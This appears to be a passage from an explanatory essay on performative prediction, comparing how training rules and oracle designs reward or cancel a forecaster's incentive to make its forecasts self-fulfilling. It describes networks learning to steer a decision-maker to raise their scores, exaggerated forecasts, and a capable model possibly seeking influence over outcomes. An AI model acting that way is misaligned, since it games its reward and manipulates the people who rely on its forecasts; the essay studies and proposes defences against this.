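Oesterheld and colleagues describe the supervised gradient as the gradient of S(p, f(p)) with a stop-gradient on f(p). A stop-gradient makes machine learning software treat a quantity as a constant when computing slopes, even if it depends on the parameters. They also describe it as a game in which one player chooses the forecast p and the other always answers with the probability f(p). The first player adjusts p as if the second player's answer were fixed. Without the stop-gradient, the same procedure climbs towards the optimal forecast.

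Following the full gradient is less reliable than it looks from the main example. If f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, a forecast of 0 earns 0.94 on average and a forecast of 1 earns 0.96. The full gradient is 1.6p − 0.78, which is negative for p below about 0.49, so a learner that starts at 0.4 goes down to 0 and stays there. According to the convergence theorem, a gradient bandit with a separate logit for each forecast would end on 1. The supervised gradient goes to 0.6 from any start.

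Neither gradient works well when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome probability jump. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, gives an example from intensive care. A ward gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. When the forecast is at or below 70%, most of these patients die, and the supervised gradient raises the forecast. When it is above 70%, most survive, and the gradient lowers it. The forecast therefore hovers around the threshold, and about 70% of these patients die on average. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, but then none of them get extra care and 90% die. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

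A learner can't find the optimum here from the formula for r′(p), since f is flat on both sides of the jump, but it can find it by trying different forecasts and comparing their payoffs. Under the Brier payoff, a forecast of 0.70 earns 0.87 on average and 0.71 earns about 0.58.

### Sampled forecasts need no model of influence

To add the influence term by calculation, a learner needs the slope of f, which it doesn't know. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) compares two ways of estimating the corresponding term for classifiers. One, from Izzo and colleagues, uses a score-function formula, which multiplies the loss by the gradient of the log-probability of the data. This method requires a formula for how the probability of the data depends on the model, and in this setting its estimate is right on average only if the noise is normally distributed.

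A gradient bandit algorithm applies the same kind of formula to its own random choice of forecast. Because it computed the probability of that choice, it doesn't need to estimate anything about the fans. Its average update is the gradient of Σ π(p)r(p), where r(p) already includes the effect of publishing p.

In the earlier comparison of 0.6 with 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 would have earned 0.04 less on average on the concerts that followed a forecast of 0.6. But publishing 0.8 raises the chance of a sell-out from 0.6 to 0.7, and a forecast of 0.8 earns 0.6 more when the concert sells out than when it doesn't. This adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, for a net gain of 0.02, which is the difference between the two arms' mean payoffs. A supervised learner's training signal includes only the 0.04 loss, while the bandit's reflects the net gain without separating the two effects.

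So the learning rule matters as much as the payoff. Two sites with different learning rules could publish the same forecasts, sell the same tickets and compute the same Brier scores, yet one would learn to forecast 0.6 and the other 1.0.

### Scoring several forecasts on one outcome

Hudson proposes making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others on the same outcome, so the rewards always add up to zero. If a forecaster pushes the world towards an outcome that is easy to predict, its rivals' scores rise too, so it gains nothing.

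The formula for r′(p) shows why this works. If the rival is a frozen copy of the learner, it publishes the same forecast and doesn't change during the update. The learner's payoff is then zero whether or not the concert sells out, so the bracket S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is zero and the influence term disappears. The supervised gradient remains because the learner can still gain by becoming more accurate than the copy.

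Hudson tested this in a toy environment. Each situation consists of eight numbers, from which a small neural network predicts the probabilities of eight outcomes under each of eight possible actions. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences then chooses an action, favouring those whose predicted outcomes it prefers. The network is scored only on its forecast for the chosen action, so it can raise its score by making hard-to-predict actions look bad. Hudson deliberately ran the gradient through the decision, so training included the influence term.

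With ordinary training, the network became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving. As the rival, Hudson tried both a frozen identical copy and a second forecast from the same network with some units randomly switched off.

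In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision. Removing the gradient through the decision and training against an identical copy reduced the steering by about the same amount. Training against the slightly different forecast reduced it faster and further.

The environment is artificial, and the network was trained on the score through an explicit gradient instead of trial and error. But Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers already use to train language models, has the same structure. It samples several answers to one question, scores them, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In a group of G forecasts, a forecast's score minus the group's average equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between its score and the average score of the others. Apart from that constant, this is Hudson's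 zero-sum payoff.

The two formulas suggest how training would treat published forecasts, but nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose the ticket site samples two forecasts for each concert, 0.6 and 1.0, publishes one at random and scores both. If it publishes 0.6, the concert sells out 60% of the time, and the 0.6 forecast scores 0.76 on average while the 1.0 forecast scores 0.60. If it publishes 1.0, the concert sells out 80% of the time, and both forecasts score 0.80 on average. The comparison therefore favours 0.6 by 0.08 on average, even though always publishing 1.0 would score higher than always publishing 0.6.

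When f is a straight line with slope below 1, the same holds for any pair of forecasts: the one closer to the self-fulfilling forecast wins on average. At the ticket site, the average update is the same as in a bandit where forecast p has a mean payoff of 0.6p − 0.5p². The slope of that payoff is 0.6 − p, which is the supervised gradient, so the best arm is 0.6.

A baseline removes the influence in this way only if it depends on the same outcome. A fixed baseline, or a payoff estimate the learner makes before the concert, leaves the average update unchanged, so the site would still move towards 1.0.

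### Past, published and hidden outcomes

Suppose half the concerts sell out when the site announces nothing. The table shows where different kinds of training would move the site's forecast if it can publish any probability.

| Training set-up | Does the forecast affect the outcome that scores it? | Forecast it moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Past concerts without a published forecast | No | 0.5 |
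| Live concerts, supervised gradient | Yes, but the update ignores this | 0.6 |
| Live concerts, two sampled forecasts compared on each | Yes, but the comparison cancels it | 0.6 |
| Live concerts, one sampled forecast on each | Yes | 1.0 |
| Live concerts, scored only when nobody sees the forecast | No | 0.5 |

Training on past concerts avoids rewarding influence only if the forecasts being scored are new. Suppose an earlier system had published 0.8, and 70% of the concerts had sold out as a result. A new forecaster trained on those results would publish 0.7, one trained on the results of that forecast would publish 0.65, and so on towards 0.6. But if the site instead fine-tuned the old system on its own published forecasts, giving more weight to those that had scored well, it would reward influence again, even though every concert was over.

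Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle works by hiding some of its forecasts. With some small probability, nobody reads the oracle's answer, and an automatic system scores it against the outcome. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle receives a payoff of zero whatever happens. Only unread answers affect the payoff, so the best answer is the expected outcome in a world where nobody reads it. The payoff for unread answers can be any proper scoring rule.

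In their experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. With one, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. If a forecast exactly matches the profit a company would make without publication, the company makes 1.3 times that amount once the forecast is published. The forecast is then about 23% too low for every company that makes a profit. For the company in the example, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

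The oracle predicts what would happen if its answer were not published, which is sometimes the wrong question. At the ticket site it would publish 0.5, and 55% of the concerts would sell out. The error is small because one forecast moves sales only moderately. For a warning, though, this kind of prediction may be just what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Scoring an oracle on its published answers would discourage such predictions.

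Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. If the site hides one forecast in 20, it needs 20 times as many concerts to collect the same number of scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that after hiding one oracle's answer, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on what people do after reading the second's. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world where the system plans, so nobody has to withhold real answers.

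### What language-model forecasters learn from

In 2025 and 2026 several groups trained language models to forecast with reinforcement learning, nearly all on events that had already happened. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In a second experiment they added about 100,000 synthetic questions. The model saw each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast date, and its reward was the negative Brier loss. On 1,265 later questions, the best version's average loss was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.151 for the market's prices. The date order imitates live forecasting, but every outcome was settled before the model made its forecast.

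In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on 5,120 past questions, using the logarithmic score and four sampled forecasts per question. They call real-world outcomes "independent of the model", which is true of their training data. They say they didn't evaluate feedback loops after deployment.

Newer systems also learn to search for evidence, but their searches return only what was available on the forecast date. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events and has it forecast each one on several dates. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 2,100 resolved questions from the same market. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for developers, also uses historical snapshots and no live search. None of these forecasts could have changed the outcome it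 was scored on.

Two systems used questions that were still open. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* took the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions and rewarded the model for matching the current market price. The price existed before the forecast, so the model couldn't influence it.

If the target were a later price and traders read the forecasts, the choice of reward would matter. With a squared-error reward, any forecast that the price then matched would get the maximum reward, so exaggerating would not increase it. With the cross-entropy reward used in the thesis's main experiment, the model would also get a higher reward by moving the price towards 0 or 1, because extreme prices have lower entropy.

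*FutureWorld* is the only one of these systems in which a forecast could, in principle, have influenced its own outcome. Its agent makes a forecast before the event, the environment stores the forecast, and the agent is rewarded once the outcome is known. But a stored forecast affects an event only if somebody involved reads it, and the design doesn't require showing it to anyone.

*we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the reverse situation, in which a model trains on past events and then forecasts open ones. The model had date-limited web access during training, and in March 2026 it won a few hundred dollars in live competitions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

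A model can also learn to exaggerate for reasons unrelated to influence. Standard GRPO divides each forecast's advantage over the group by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of two different forecasts, the better-scoring one therefore gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference in their scores. The higher forecast gets +1 whenever the event happens. If the true probability is 60%, this happens 60% of the time, so training pushes the forecast towards 1.

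Ye and colleagues prove a general version for events with several outcomes and large groups, in which dividing by the standard deviation shifts the target away from the true probabilities unless the scores are equally spread under every outcome. The shift can also flatten a forecast, but Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found that the division made their model's forecasts more extreme. With it, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. So an overconfident forecaster has not necessarily learned to influence its outcomes.

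### Selection outside the gradient

Even if the learning rule ignores a forecast's influence on its outcome, developers may reward that influence when they choose between models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change their own future data. In one test, an agent cooperates or defects in every round. Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. The agents used REINFORCE and received credit only for the immediate reward, so they learned to defect, as intended.

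The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The learning rule inside each agent was still short-sighted, but the selection favoured agents that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. Similarly, in a supervised version of the test, plain gradient descent did not learn to make later data easier to predict, but population-based training often did.

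Selection wasn't the only cause. Q-learning agents, which estimate the value of each action, kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though they had no outer selection and counted only immediate rewards. An agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly cooperates right after cooperating, which makes the average reward for cooperating look better than it should.

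In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made the system more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. This happened only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Weaker recommenders shifted their users less with population-based training than without it.

In these tests, the benefit of influence comes in a later round. A published forecast gets that benefit in the same payoff, so the REINFORCE agent that passed the test would still learn to publish 1.0 at the ticket site. Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners between copies of the environment so that others receive the later benefits. This wouldn't help at the ticket site, which scores the forecast before any rotation. In their own experiments, rotation worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

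Selecting between finished models can be much faster than learning. Suppose the ticket company tests two versions of its forecaster in similar halls, one that always publishes 0.6 and one that always publishes 1.0. If it keeps the version with the higher average score after 100 concerts each, it will keep the exaggerating version about 83% of the time. A gradient bandit needs thousands of concerts to make the same choice. This could happen even if the company had trained both versions on past concerts to avoid rewarding influence.

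### Can a model seek influence that training never rewarded?

There is a simple argument that careful training solves the problem. Training rewards a self-fulfilling or exaggerated forecast only if the forecast affects the outcome used to score it. If developers train only on forecasts that no one reads before the event, training never rewards influence, however capable the model is.

A capable model may not have to discover its influence by trial and error. A language model has read about bank runs and hype, and could work out that its own forecasts might come true because people believe them. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists two ways this could matter: the model might search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or a habit it learned on past events might carry over to events it can influence.

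Past data can't settle which habit a model has learned. Consider three rules:

- publish the chance of a sell-out if nobody sees a forecast;
- publish a number that will be accurate once people have seen it;
- publish the number with the highest expected score.

On past concerts without a published forecast, all three rules give 0.5 and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. On a live concert, they give 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. For a bank run, several forecasts could come true, so even the rule of publishing an accurate number doesn't determine which one to publish.

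So the reply holds in principle, but that doesn't make influence likely. The model would need to know how people react to its forecasts and to aim for a high score on a forecast that no longer affects its training. None of the experiments above tested whether forecasters trained on past events influence outcomes in this way once people read their forecasts. Some people find the idea far-fetched and worry more about AI systems that act on goals directly.

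The counterfactual oracle gives somewhat more protection than training on past events. Scoring of hidden answers continues after deployment, and the oracle can't determine in advance whether people will read a given answer. A model that optimizes for reward therefore still does best by forecasting 0.5. If the model instead optimizes for the accuracy of the forecasts people read, hiding some forecasts doesn't remove its incentive to exaggerate the others.
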